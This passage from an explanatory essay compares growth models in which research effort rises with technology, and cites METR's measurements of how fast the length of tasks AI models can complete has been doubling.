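|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | dA/dt ∝ A^0.8 | a power law, eventually about t⁵ |
| Rises just enough to offset the difficulty | dA/dt ∝ A | exponential |
| Rises in proportion to the technology | dA/dt ∝ A^1.8 | hyperbolic, until something else limits it |

In the past, research effort depended on the number of trained people, which can't double every two years. If AI systems do the research, effort may rise with the technology itself, as in the last row. The feedback between people and ideas that ended when families became smaller would then resume, with machines in place of people. Slow experiments, electricity shortages and the time needed to build factories could limit this feedback. So the growing research effort needed for each advance is a reason to expect a slowdown only if the supply of researchers, human or AI, fails to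 keep pace.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the pace of AI directly by tracking the length of tasks that models complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour by March 2025. For more recent models, METR puts the doubling time at roughly four months, so by this measure progress has been faster than exponential.

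The last row of the table predicts a shrinking doubling time. But a shrinking doubling time doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up the research, because companies also spent far more on chips and staff over the same years.

These figures cover a few years and one kind of technology, and they could change within months. They are still far better evidence about the next few years than any curve fitted to events as far back as the origin of life, because they measure the process being predicted. New findings about the pace of biological evolution, such as evidence that trilobites evolved more slowly than their ancestors, would not change them.

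Technology, like evolution, has no single rate of change. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown at an increasing rate, computing per dollar has grown at a fairly steady rate, and world output took longer to double after 2000 than in the 1960s and early 1970s.
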